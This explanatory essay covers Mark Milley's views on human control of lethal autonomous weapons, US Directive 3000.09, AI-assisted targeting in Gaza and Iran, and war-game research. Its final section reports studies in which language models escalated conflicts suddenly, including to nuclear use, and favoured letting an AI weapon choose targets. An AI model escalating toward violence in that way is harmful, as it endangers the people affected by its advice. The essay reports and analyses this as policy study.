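# Mark Milley on human control over lethal force by autonomous weapons

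## Milley's role and the US policy on autonomous weapons

Mark Milley is a retired US Army general who served as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior post in the American armed forces, from October 2019 to September 2023. Before that he was the Army's chief of staff for four years, and after retiring he took posts at Princeton and Georgetown universities. He has spoken often, in office and since, about robots and artificial intelligence (AI) in war, and about whether a person should have to make each decision to kill.

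The chairman outranks every other American officer but commands no forces. By law he is the principal military adviser to the president and the secretary of defense, and orders run from the president through the secretary to the commanders in the field. So when Milley as chairman described US policy on autonomous weapons, he was mostly reporting a rule that civilian officials had approved, Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the revised text that took effect on January 25, 2023, while Milley was chairman. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) makes the chairman responsible for developing joint doctrine and training for these weapons and for assessing the military need for them. It gives the vice chairman, but not the chairman, a vote on whether particular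 weapons go ahead.

### Autonomy and the loop

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The distinction depends on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the weapon is, so a fairly crude missile can be autonomous and a very sophisticated one semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon also doesn't have to contain AI, as a defence official pointed out when the revision appeared, according to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

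Most public argument describes a person as in, on or out of "the loop", phrases that the directive does not contain. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short guide that Congress's research staff keep up to date, roughly matches them to the directive's categories as follows.

| Place of the person | What the person does | Category in the directive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
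| In the loop | Approves each attack before it happens | Semi-autonomous | A pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile at it |
| On the loop | Watches, and can stop the system | Operator-supervised autonomous | A ship's gun shoots at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor stands ready to halt it |
| Out of the loop | Activates the weapon and takes no further part | Autonomous, without supervision | A drone circles over an area, searches for radars and dives on any it finds |

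The match in the first row is not perfect, because an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group instead of a single target, so one human decision can cover several strikes. The Department of Defense gives as examples a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A whole type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count as a specific group, so a weapon that an operator sends out to find any tank of that model is autonomous.

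### What the directive requires

The policy's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. In an August 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called it "a flexible term" and explained that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Research Service adds that human judgment means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander can do much of this before launch. Many campaigners and some states want international law to require more, which they call "meaningful human control", a disputed term.

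The testing and legal requirements are much more concrete. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the state of the system, and switch its functions on and off by clear procedures. Lawyers must review the weapon. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates it must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are the standing orders on when troops may fire. The policy allows for some failures, since the department defines minimising them as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's aims.

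Autonomous weapons must pass two senior reviews in addition to the ordinary procurement process. Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Before the forces field it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. In the first review, the officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that there are plans for testing. In the second, they check that controls, training and doctrine have worked in demonstrations, that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, and that the legal review is complete. If engineers later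 change the algorithms, or commanders want to use the weapon against substantially different targets or in substantially different surroundings, the review process starts again.

Four classes of weapon do not need these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against time-critical or saturation attacks;
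- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, for instance electronic jamming.

The second class is the one that bears on speed. A saturation attack sends in more missiles or drones at once than a crew could deal with one at a time, and a sailor who had to approve each shot might well approve the last few too late. Here the Pentagon already accepts a person on the loop, and does not ask three senior officials to think about it first. But the exemptions for autonomous weapons all cover attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment, and not on people. It follows that an autonomous weapon built to pick out human beings needs both reviews, whether or not an operator supervises it. (The Congressional Research Service describes the senior review as covering some semi-autonomous weapons too. The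 directive's own text exempts them unless they also have an autonomous mode.)

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The waiver covers only the reviews, so the standard of human judgment and the duty to test still apply. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

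It is hard for outsiders to judge how much the reviews restrain anyone. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" the senior review, seven years after the Pentagon created it. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one, or the reviews could have taken place in secret. When civil society groups asked in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a spokesperson gave much the same answer that September. Congress has since required a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but it goes to the defence committees.

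### Why the directive is neither a ban nor a rule of human approval

US policy does not forbid weapons that kill without a human decision, although news reports have often said it does. The Congressional Research Service explicitly corrects this mistake. The 2023 revision did not tighten the policy much. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a new working group to help officials through the reviews, but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

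Suppose the Air Force wants a drone that flies into an area where the enemy jams all radio links, looks for mobile air-defence launchers and destroys the ones it finds. No operator can reach it after launch, so the person is out of the loop. It attacks equipment, but it is not defending anything and nobody supervises it, so no exemption applies and the three officials must approve it twice. They may refuse, or they may approve it if they are satisfied with the tests, the legal review and the limits on time and area. Commanders can then use it without anyone approving each strike. The human judgment is in deciding whether to send it, where, for how long and against what.

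Hicks put the policy more simply in 2023, when she said that a human is always "responsible" for the use of force. That year she also launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within about two years. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) connected the plan with the question of weapons that kill on their own. Her statement means that a human must answer for an attack, but it does not promise a human in the loop, who would have to approve the attack beforehand. A captain who switches the ship's gun to automatic is responsible for what it hits, including a friendly aircraft, even though the captain approved none of the shots. The commander who launches the drone over the jammed area is responsible in the same way.

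The word has the same meaning in the directive. There, the Department of Defense reprints the first of its ethical principles for AI, which is that its personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care "while remaining responsible" for developing, deploying and using AI. Hicks's statement is therefore accurate for every row of the table above, including the last.

Congress can also confuse ultimate responsibility with authority over each use of force, though they are different safeguards and only authority over each use could put a person in the loop. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) described it as a way to make sure that humans retain authority over lethal force.

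### Where the directive stands in December 2026

The January 2023 directive is the latest version confirmed to have been issued, but the deadline for a revision ordered by the president has passed. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It gave the secretary of defense, whom the administration now calls the secretary of war, 90 days to update the directive, until September 3. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for keeping and updating the existing definitions. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the new text since then. The law requires the secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, but it does not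 require anyone to notify the public.

The memorandum did not change the rules on human judgment, and it does not address whether a person must approve an attack. It does require the Pentagon to review the directive every year, whereas just over ten years passed between the first version and the 2023 one. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy of speeding up the adoption of AI by, among other things, "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Officials could read the senior reviews as such a barrier. They could also point to the assurance clauses, which require AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which a person on the loop would have.

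In a letter that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the 90-day timetable allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons and other systems. He also warned that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace abroad after an accident, and that this gave adversaries a reason to provoke one by manipulating weapons the Pentagon had fielded hastily.

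By then, a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had shown how little the existing policy rules out. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon decided in January 2026 that its suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to remove contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company in February and March. Anthropic's terms were stricter than the directive, under which such weapons can be lawful and can be permitted after review.

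Others want the directive to cover more than weapons in the usual sense. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend it to mission planning. One analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change". The think tank CSIS similarly argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. At present, an officer who approves a target from a software-generated list is in the loop, however little time the officer has to examine it.

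Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising around these weapons. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. It should begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". The 2023 directive requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit autonomous weapons for senior review. If the new command is to develop its own weapons, the Pentagon will have to decide whether the command must submit them too.

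## What Milley has said about human control and about speed

Most of Milley's public recommendations are about how fast the United States should buy robots and AI and how fast its commanders should be able to make decisions. On human control, he has mostly described US policy or said which way he leans. The main exception is a 2024 article in which he and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, recommended keeping military AI under human command.

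### The argument for speed

In 2019, after President Trump chose Milley as chairman, senators asked him which investments would improve the military balance in the Indo-Pacific. He answered in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for GEN Mark A. Milley, U.S. Army* that hypersonic weapons, AI and robotics would be "key" to keeping the American advantage over China. He named AI again at his confirmation hearing, according to the U.S. Army's *Milley talks modernization at confirmation hearing*. Both times he was recommending what to buy and did not address who should decide to fire.

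In December 2020, as chairman, Milley was still cautious about where the technology would lead. In a talk with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, he said that tank units without crews, squadrons without pilots and ships without sailors were "theoretically conceivable", but added, "I'm not saying it's going to happen" (Garamone, *Milley Makes Case for U.S. Military Keeping Up With Global, Technology Changes*). He expected advanced countries to make significant use of the new technologies from the mid-to-late 2030s, the early 2040s or perhaps the middle of the century. He was more certain that the country that mastered them, and developed the right organisations and leaders to use them, would have "a decisive advantage in the next conflict".

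Milley explained why speed matters in a May 2023 speech, which he later turned into an article. *Innovation and National Security* describes Napoleon as an insomniac who got up at two in the morning to write his orders, and whose marshals were attacking before the British had finished their tea. Napoleon had gone through the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) faster than his opponents. A commander observes the situation, works out what it means, decides and acts, then starts again. A side that keeps finishing first leaves the other responding to things that have already changed. Milley expects AI and quantum computing to give this advantage to the country that first masters their military use.

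But Napoleon gained his hours by getting up early, and he still made the decisions himself. The story is a good argument for faster staff work, but not for leaving the decision to a machine. AI can do much of that staff work without firing anything, by sorting sensor data and suggesting options. The question of whether a machine should decide arises later, when a computer can observe and orient in seconds and a person who needs a minute to decide is the slowest part of the loop.

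Milley came close to discussing human control over lethal force in an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, broadcast in October 2023. According to the transcript on OODA Loop, a website for executives, he first described AI as helping humans decide. He then said that one could "theoretically" program computers to make the decisions themselves, "which would be a whole new world", but he didn't say whether he wanted that.

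Milley's historical evidence for a decisive advantage is Germany. In the May 2023 speech, he said that every great power had tanks, aircraft and radio between the world wars, but Germany combined them best and overran Europe in 18 months. Germany then lost the war, so the example supports only an early advantage. Milley uses it that way himself when he warns that the United States may not have 18 months to catch up. German commanders gave the orders throughout, and the example also suggests that training and organisation matter at least as much as machines.

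Two months later, in *Strategic Inflection Point*, Milley (2023) built on the argument to recommend that the armed forces adapt "much faster" and that a new joint organisation under a senior leader design the future force. He warned that adversaries might not restrain new technologies on ethical grounds, but did not say which restraints the United States should keep. Neither this essay nor the May speech mentions human approval of lethal force. The "nearly autonomous" organisations he wanted are small military units that can fight with little guidance from higher command.

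### From "theoretically conceivable" to a third of the force

Meanwhile his forecasts became firmer. In a podcast he recorded while still chairman, apparently in March 2023, he predicted that robots would make up much of the world's armies, navies and air forces within 15 years, perhaps sooner, according to the South China Morning Post's *Top US general predicts much of world’s armies, navies and air forces*. In the May speech he expected a pilotless "or at least partially piloted" air force in 10 to 15 years, and a similar navy and tank force. By June 2024 he thought the world was "on the cusp" of this shift, though he said there would still be pilots, sailors and soldiers, as the government-technology news site MeriTalk reported.

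At an event held by the news outlet Axios in July 2024, Milley guessed that "a third, maybe 25% to a third" of the US military would be robotic in ten to fifteen years, according to Ceder, a journalist at Military Times. He added that AI systems could command and control these robots. Axios disclosed in *Gen. Mark Milley says we are amidst "the most fundamental change"* (2024) that the aircraft-engine maker GE Aerospace sponsored the event.

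Milley's tone changed more than his dates did between 2020 and July 2024. Ten to fifteen years from July 2024 is 2034 to 2039, roughly the early end of the range he gave in 2020. He dropped the later dates and the word "theoretically", and he gave a figure for the result. He called the figure a guess and gave no method for it.

Milley's forecast is also about robots, which need not be autonomous weapons. A remotely piloted drone is a robot with a person in the loop. Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* mentioned machines that carry supplies or haul wounded soldiers off the battlefield, which may be unarmed. A third of the force could be robotic while a person approved every shot, if there were enough people and the radio links worked.

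Milley's confidence that military AI would bring a decisive advantage has varied. In June 2024 he said that whoever optimised it, including terrorist organisations, "will have a decisive advantage". At the Axios event a month later, he called the advantage "very significant" and "potentially decisive".

### How he described the policy

Milley described US policy most clearly in an NPR interview in June 2023 (Michigan Public, *The U.S.' top general reflects on the changing face of war*, 2023). He said that the policy on military AI was "to ensure that humans remain in the decision-making loop", and that this was not "necessarily" the policy of adversaries who were also developing AI.

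The revised directive had been in force for more than four months, and its standard was "appropriate levels of human judgment". Milley described it correctly if he meant that a person always decides whether to send a weapon, where and against what, but he overstated how strict it was if he meant that a person approves each attack, which is the usual meaning of "in the loop".

Reporters mostly chose the strict meaning. NPR's introduction to the interview said the United States had resolved that people, not computers, should keep making life-or-death decisions, and it left out the "necessarily" in Milley's remark about adversaries. Geo News' *Gen Mark Milley warns US against dangers of military AI going rogue* (2023), an account of the *60 Minutes* interview, said that all decisions must go through a human OODA loop. The same sentence also quoted the directive's actual standard, which does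 not require this.

The coverage of the July 2024 event has the same problem. Axios wrote that US policy "requires a human to pull the trigger", which is wrong for any weapon that the directive classes as autonomous. Ceder paraphrased Milley as saying that under current policy a human must always be involved and in charge when robots use lethal munitions. A commander who launches a drone and lets it choose its targets is arguably involved and in charge, so this version can be consistent with the directive. But it is hard to know from a paraphrase how strictly Milley himself put it.

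In the NPR interview, Milley also gave his personal view on arms control. He recalled that countries had limited powerful weapons before and saw "potential opportunities" for international regimes to limit some military uses of AI, but he didn't propose a treaty or name a weapon that one should cover. When the *60 Minutes* interviewer asked whether the new kind of warfare made war more likely, he replied, "It could," according to *General Mark Milley The 60 Minutes Interview*, a transcript published by the transcription company Rev. Geo News quoted a longer answer, in which he spoke of legal, ethical and moral implications that people were only beginning to understand. He gave no further reason for this view, which was also personal.

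### "I lean toward humans in the loop"

At the Axios event, Milley said, "I lean toward humans in the loop," and added that people would have to "come to grips with" the matter in the next decade or so. He expressed a preference without committing to it, and left the question to others. He expects the military to acquire most of the robots in that same decade, so the armed forces might design and buy many of them before anyone has decided how much control a person should keep.

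Milley's reasons come partly from a distinction he draws between the nature of war and its character. The nature of war is that one side tries to impose its political will on another by organised violence, with the fear and confusion this involves, and he thinks this hardly changes. Its character is how, where and with what weapons people fight, which changes often. In the NPR interview he connected this distinction with machines, saying that the nature of war "is built upon the assumption that human beings are driving ...".

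In July 2024 Milley gave a moral reason for human control. Ceder reported him as saying that the current thinking is that humans have an ethical framework for making decisions, which should come before everything else, whereas technology has no morality. Milley presented this as the thinking behind the policy, though it fits his own leaning. He then imagined a robot with AI that could make its own decisions and asked, "Is that something the world wants?"

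The argument from the nature of war gives little support for requiring a human in the loop. A war that a president chooses and generals plan is still a political act by human beings, even if machines pick the individual targets. The moral argument applies more directly to killing, but a person's ethics can affect an attack only where that person decides something. Suppose an operator sends a drone against missile launchers, and an hour later a bus full of civilians stops beside one of them. The operator's ethical framework guided the decision to launch, but it can't affect the strike unless somebody is still watching and can call it off.

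Milley's premise that machines have no morality leads to a human in the loop only if each strike needs its own moral decision, which he hasn't said. He also hasn't said whether it would be enough to have a person on the loop, who could stop an attack. It is unclear whether his leaning extends to the ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself, how much time a person needs for approval to be meaningful, or what he would advise if an enemy were winning because its weapons didn't wait for approval. Someone who favours autonomous weapons could accept his premise and reply that it matters more whether the weapons kill fewer civilians.

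### The *Foreign Affairs* article

Milley and Schmidt (2024) suggested in *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* (*Foreign Affairs*, September/October 2024) that automation "could prove essential to saving civilian lives", because more fighting will take place in cities. They also admitted that civilian casualties in Gaza and Ukraine cast doubt on the idea that wars are becoming less deadly.

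Most of the article is about how far behind the United States is. It predicts that increasingly autonomous weapons and powerful algorithms will dominate future wars, and that ground robots will lead the first phase of the fighting. Cost is a large part of its case. A simple drone can cost $500, and ten of them can immobilise a Russian tank worth $10 million. Iran's missile and drone attack on Israel in April 2024 cost at most $100 million by the article's figures, while the United States and Israel spent more than $2 billion stopping it. Cheap weapons therefore make attacking easier, including for terrorists and insurgents. This may be part of what Milley had in mind when he said that AI could make war more likely.

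Milley and Schmidt recommend changing how the Pentagon buys weapons. Its ten-year procurement cycles can tie it to outdated technology, so they want shorter contracts wherever possible and more suppliers. Five large companies received over 30 percent of the Defense Department's contract money in 2022, while venture-backed firms received less than one percent of its contracts in 2023. Milley and Schmidt want those shares to be "far more equal", and they expect small startups to design the next cheap drones, as in Ukraine. They then disclose that Schmidt has long invested in defence technology companies. He could profit if the Pentagon took the advice, which is a reason to discount the part about startups a little, though the advice may still be sound and Milley had been calling for faster modernisation for years.

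They also want small, highly mobile units equipped with drones, under leaders with the training and authority to make important combat decisions. The model is US special forces, in which Milley once served. Such units would keep fighting if an enemy cut their links to headquarters. They don't discuss what this would mean for human control. If headquarters is out of reach, anyone who approves a strike has to be in the unit, probably a junior officer with little time and no lawyer at hand. If the unit also loses contact with its drones, nobody can approve their strikes.

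Milley and Schmidt call talks between the United States and China essential to controlling AI, but they want strict American controls "even if China won't cooperate". They say AI systems should be able to tell military targets from civilian ones, and that the United States must keep the systems "under human command" and test them continuously in real-world conditions. They also want it to press other countries to do the same, and to restrict access to military AI for those that refuse. These are the firmest recommendations on human control that Milley has signed, though it is impossible to tell which of the two men chose the words. Much of this was already American policy, since the directive required realistic testing and compliance with the law of war, but the economic pressure on other countries went further.

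"Under human command" is weaker than "in the loop". A platoon is under its lieutenant's command, but the lieutenant does not approve each shot. The phrase is about as permissive as Hicks's statement that a human is always responsible, because a commander who launches an autonomous drone can satisfy both. The demand that AI should recognise civilian targets also makes most sense for weapons that choose targets themselves. The authors plainly expect such weapons, because they want the "next generation of autonomous weapons" to respect liberal values and human rights.

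Some of the fighting Milley and Schmidt foresee would be difficult with a person in the loop. They write that algorithms that can "make split-second decisions" will guide the robots in cities. Nobody could approve such decisions one at a time, but they may not have meant decisions to fire, since their example is a swarm of Israeli drones that decided together where to fly. Taiwan is a harder case because its defenders would have to hit an enormous number of Chinese assault craft in a very short time to stop an invasion, and they think uncrewed systems may be the only effective way to do it. If American drones selected the craft by themselves, the directive would require both senior reviews, because its exemption for defense against saturation attacks does not cover hunting an invasion fleet. Milley and Schmidt don't say whether they would want a person to approve each strike.

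Their best example of human control is from 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for incoming nuclear missiles, and the officer on duty judged that the alarm was false. It shows how human judgment can help when a mistake would be catastrophic, but checking a warning is a different task from approving hundreds of strikes on landing craft. They also credit China with more restraint than Milley's 2023 remark about adversaries might suggest. They write that Beijing prohibits AI systems from making choices in live situations, though they think this may change.

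When Milley and Schmidt discussed the article on NPR in August 2024, Milley again stressed speed. He said the United States needed to "put the pedal to the metal" and completely overhaul its procurement systems, but he didn't mention human control (KSJD, *Why the US isn't ready for the wars of the future*).

Milley's known statements on lethal autonomy end in 2024, before the president ordered the new directive and before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In March 2026 a group that included several retired admirals and generals wrote to Congress about that dispute. In their letter, reproduced in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026), they defended the principle that AI should not power weapons that select and attack targets without human oversight. Milley is not among the signatories, but the organisers may never have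 asked him.

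## Evidence from war games and recent wars

Milley wants American commanders to decide faster than their opponents, but he also leans toward having a person approve each attack. These aims can conflict because approval takes time. How much they conflict depends on the target and on how many people the military is willing to pay to check attacks.

### Why speed puts pressure on approval

The pessimistic argument begins with Milley's own premise that the side with the faster decision cycle tends to win. Having a person approve each attack slows the cycle, so each side gains by removing the approval, whatever the other side does. It gets ahead of an opponent who keeps approval and avoids falling behind one who has dropped it. If both drop it, neither has a speed advantage and both have lost the human check on attacks.

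The time saved by removing human approval depends on how long the other steps take. If a staff needs six hours to find a target and plan the strike, and an officer needs ten minutes to approve it, removing the approval would shorten the cycle by less than three percent. But if computers did all the other work in ten seconds and the officer took a minute, removing the approval would make the cycle seven times faster. The temptation to remove it therefore grows as the machines improve. The argument for speed also leaves out mistakes, such as hitting friendly troops, which may do more harm than the added speed is worth.

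Commanders can avoid the delay by approving a plan, an area or a group of targets in advance, but they must then decide before they know what will be there when the weapon arrives. AI can also free time for judgment. If software cut the six hours of planning to one, the officer could spend half an hour on the approval instead of ten minutes, and the cycle would still end more than four hours sooner. But commanders may prefer to use the saved hours to attack more targets, in which case each target would get no more attention than before.

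### How many people approval would take

The table compares a force that plans 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, with a ship that 200 drones reach within one minute. The strike rate is close to one the press reported from Iran in 2026, and the 20-second figure comes from a report on Gaza. The 10-minute and two-hour figures are assumptions, as are the size and timing of the swarm.

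| Task | Time per approval | Total human time | People needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 planned strikes in 24 hours | 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1, for less than a shift |
| 1,000 planned strikes in 24 hours | 10 minutes | 167 hours | About 7, around the clock |
| 1,000 planned strikes in 24 hours | 2 hours | 2,000 hours | About 83, around the clock |
| 200 drones in one minute | 20 seconds | 67 minutes | 67, all in the same minute |

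Keeping seven reviewers on duty around the clock takes 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A military that can launch 1,000 strikes a day can surely find 21 people, and probably the 250 needed if each review took two hours, so human approval of planned strikes is a matter of staffing.

Human control is impossible against the swarm if people must decide on each drone separately. One operator would have 0.3 seconds per drone. Sixty-seven operators would have 20 seconds each, but they would have to divide the drones among themselves without overlapping, and some would decide only as their drone arrived. One person can still switch the guns to automatic and watch them, and the Pentagon's directive exempts this kind of defence from senior review. A mistake with these guns also usually does less harm, because most of what they hit is uncrewed.

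The invasion fleet that Milley and Schmidt imagine off Taiwan falls in between. If 500 landing craft crossed in two hours (again an assumption), ten reviewers splitting the work would have almost two and a half minutes per craft, enough to look at a picture of it if the radio links work.

### Lavender in Gaza

Milley and Schmidt's example of too little oversight is Lavender, an Israeli AI program. They wrote that the Israeli military used it to identify potential militants and to target their homes with airstrikes in densely populated Gaza. They also gave a figure of 20 seconds for authorising each attack, which they took from +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. The magazine's April 2024 report relied on Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. It said the officers used the 20 seconds mostly to check that the person Lavender had marked was a man.

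The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts may be closer than they sound, because officers can treat a database's output as a list of targets, and a rule requiring independent examination doesn't determine how long an analyst spends on it. To settle this, outsiders would need the military's records of how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a name.

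If +972 is right, a human was in the loop for each of these strikes but could hardly have noticed an error in the intelligence. At that pace, one officer could approve all 1,000 strikes in the table within one shift. A force can therefore strike quickly and still have a person approve each strike if it accepts a very weak check, and a policy that requires only a person's approval would not prevent this.

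### Maven and the Minab school

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. In November, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven, the Pentagon's AI-enabled targeting system, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The software company Palantir supplies Maven.

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to Frankel's (2026) Associated Press article *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*. A UN fact-finding mission found that at least 156 people were killed, most of them children. It concluded that the Americans had aimed a Tomahawk cruise missile at the school and that the United States had committed war crimes, according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (YAC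 News, 2026), published in September. Knowing that the Americans aimed at the school doesn't explain why they took it for a target.

The Pentagon has investigated that question and kept the answer secret. It began an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that by mid-October the report had been almost finished for months, but advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth had told staff it would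 not be released until after the November 3 elections at the earliest. Newsweek wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings by November 26.

What the public has instead is a leak. Officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. A partisan newsletter passed this on under a stronger headline, Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The officials named AI as one cause among several, and the Pentagon itself has not publicly blamed it. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, which was then in its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario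 Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*

A Tomahawk normally flies to a target that people chose before launch. If Amodei's description holds for this strike, somebody approved it, and the school was hit with a human in the loop. If the leak is accurate, a longer look might not have helped. An officer who studies an old satellite image for ten minutes sees the same building as one who glances at it for 20 seconds. The officer needs a newer image or an analyst who knows the building's current use. Erfan writes that the AI system was doing work that used to take human analysts hours. That work is closer to the table's two-hour row than to its ten-minute one, and staff cuts make it harder for people to keep doing it.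 Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

Outsiders can't determine from either war how often human reviewers catch mistakes, because nobody has published the number of bad targets that reviewers rejected or an error rate from comparable campaigns without AI. The failure at the school could be isolated or typical of the system. Still, a single well-documented case can refute the claim that human approval guarantees a real check, and the Pentagon's report could provide that documentation for Minab.

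### Do AI models escalate more than people?

Milley and Schmidt also worry about AI that advises on or decides whether to go to war. They write that in war games, AI models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic "tend to suddenly escalate" to war, including nuclear war, compared with human players. They don't name a study, but the companies and wording fit *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024).

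Rivera and colleagues simulated 14 days of dealings among eight imaginary countries. In each game, one language model played all eight. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting situations, and scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

All five models escalated at first, and in some games this score rose by more than 50 percent from one day to the next. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26 in games that began without conflict. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.0 never launched one, but a raw version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7 percent of its actions.

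Milley and Schmidt are right about the sudden escalation, but they wrongly suggest that Anthropic's model used nuclear weapons. Their comparison with humans is even weaker, because the experiment had no human players. Rivera and colleagues only remark that people in other similar games tended to be more cautious.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models in the same war game. Each team advised the US president in a crisis near Taiwan, first setting the rules for a new AI weapon and then responding after it had accidentally killed Chinese militiamen. Each model played by simulating a team of people. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

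The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. After a restrained first move, the experts turned aggressive in 65 percent of cases and the models in 73 to 86 percent. The game had no nuclear option, so it can't support the claim about nuclear war. Its results also give a reason not to idealise human judgment. Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the AI weapon was accurate and others that it was not, with no detectable effect on the experts' choices.

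How much a model escalates also depends on its instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's game with one small model. When they told it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. They ran only ten games per setting and did not measure whether countries that escalated less achieved their aims. An operator could presumably also write instructions that make a model escalate more.

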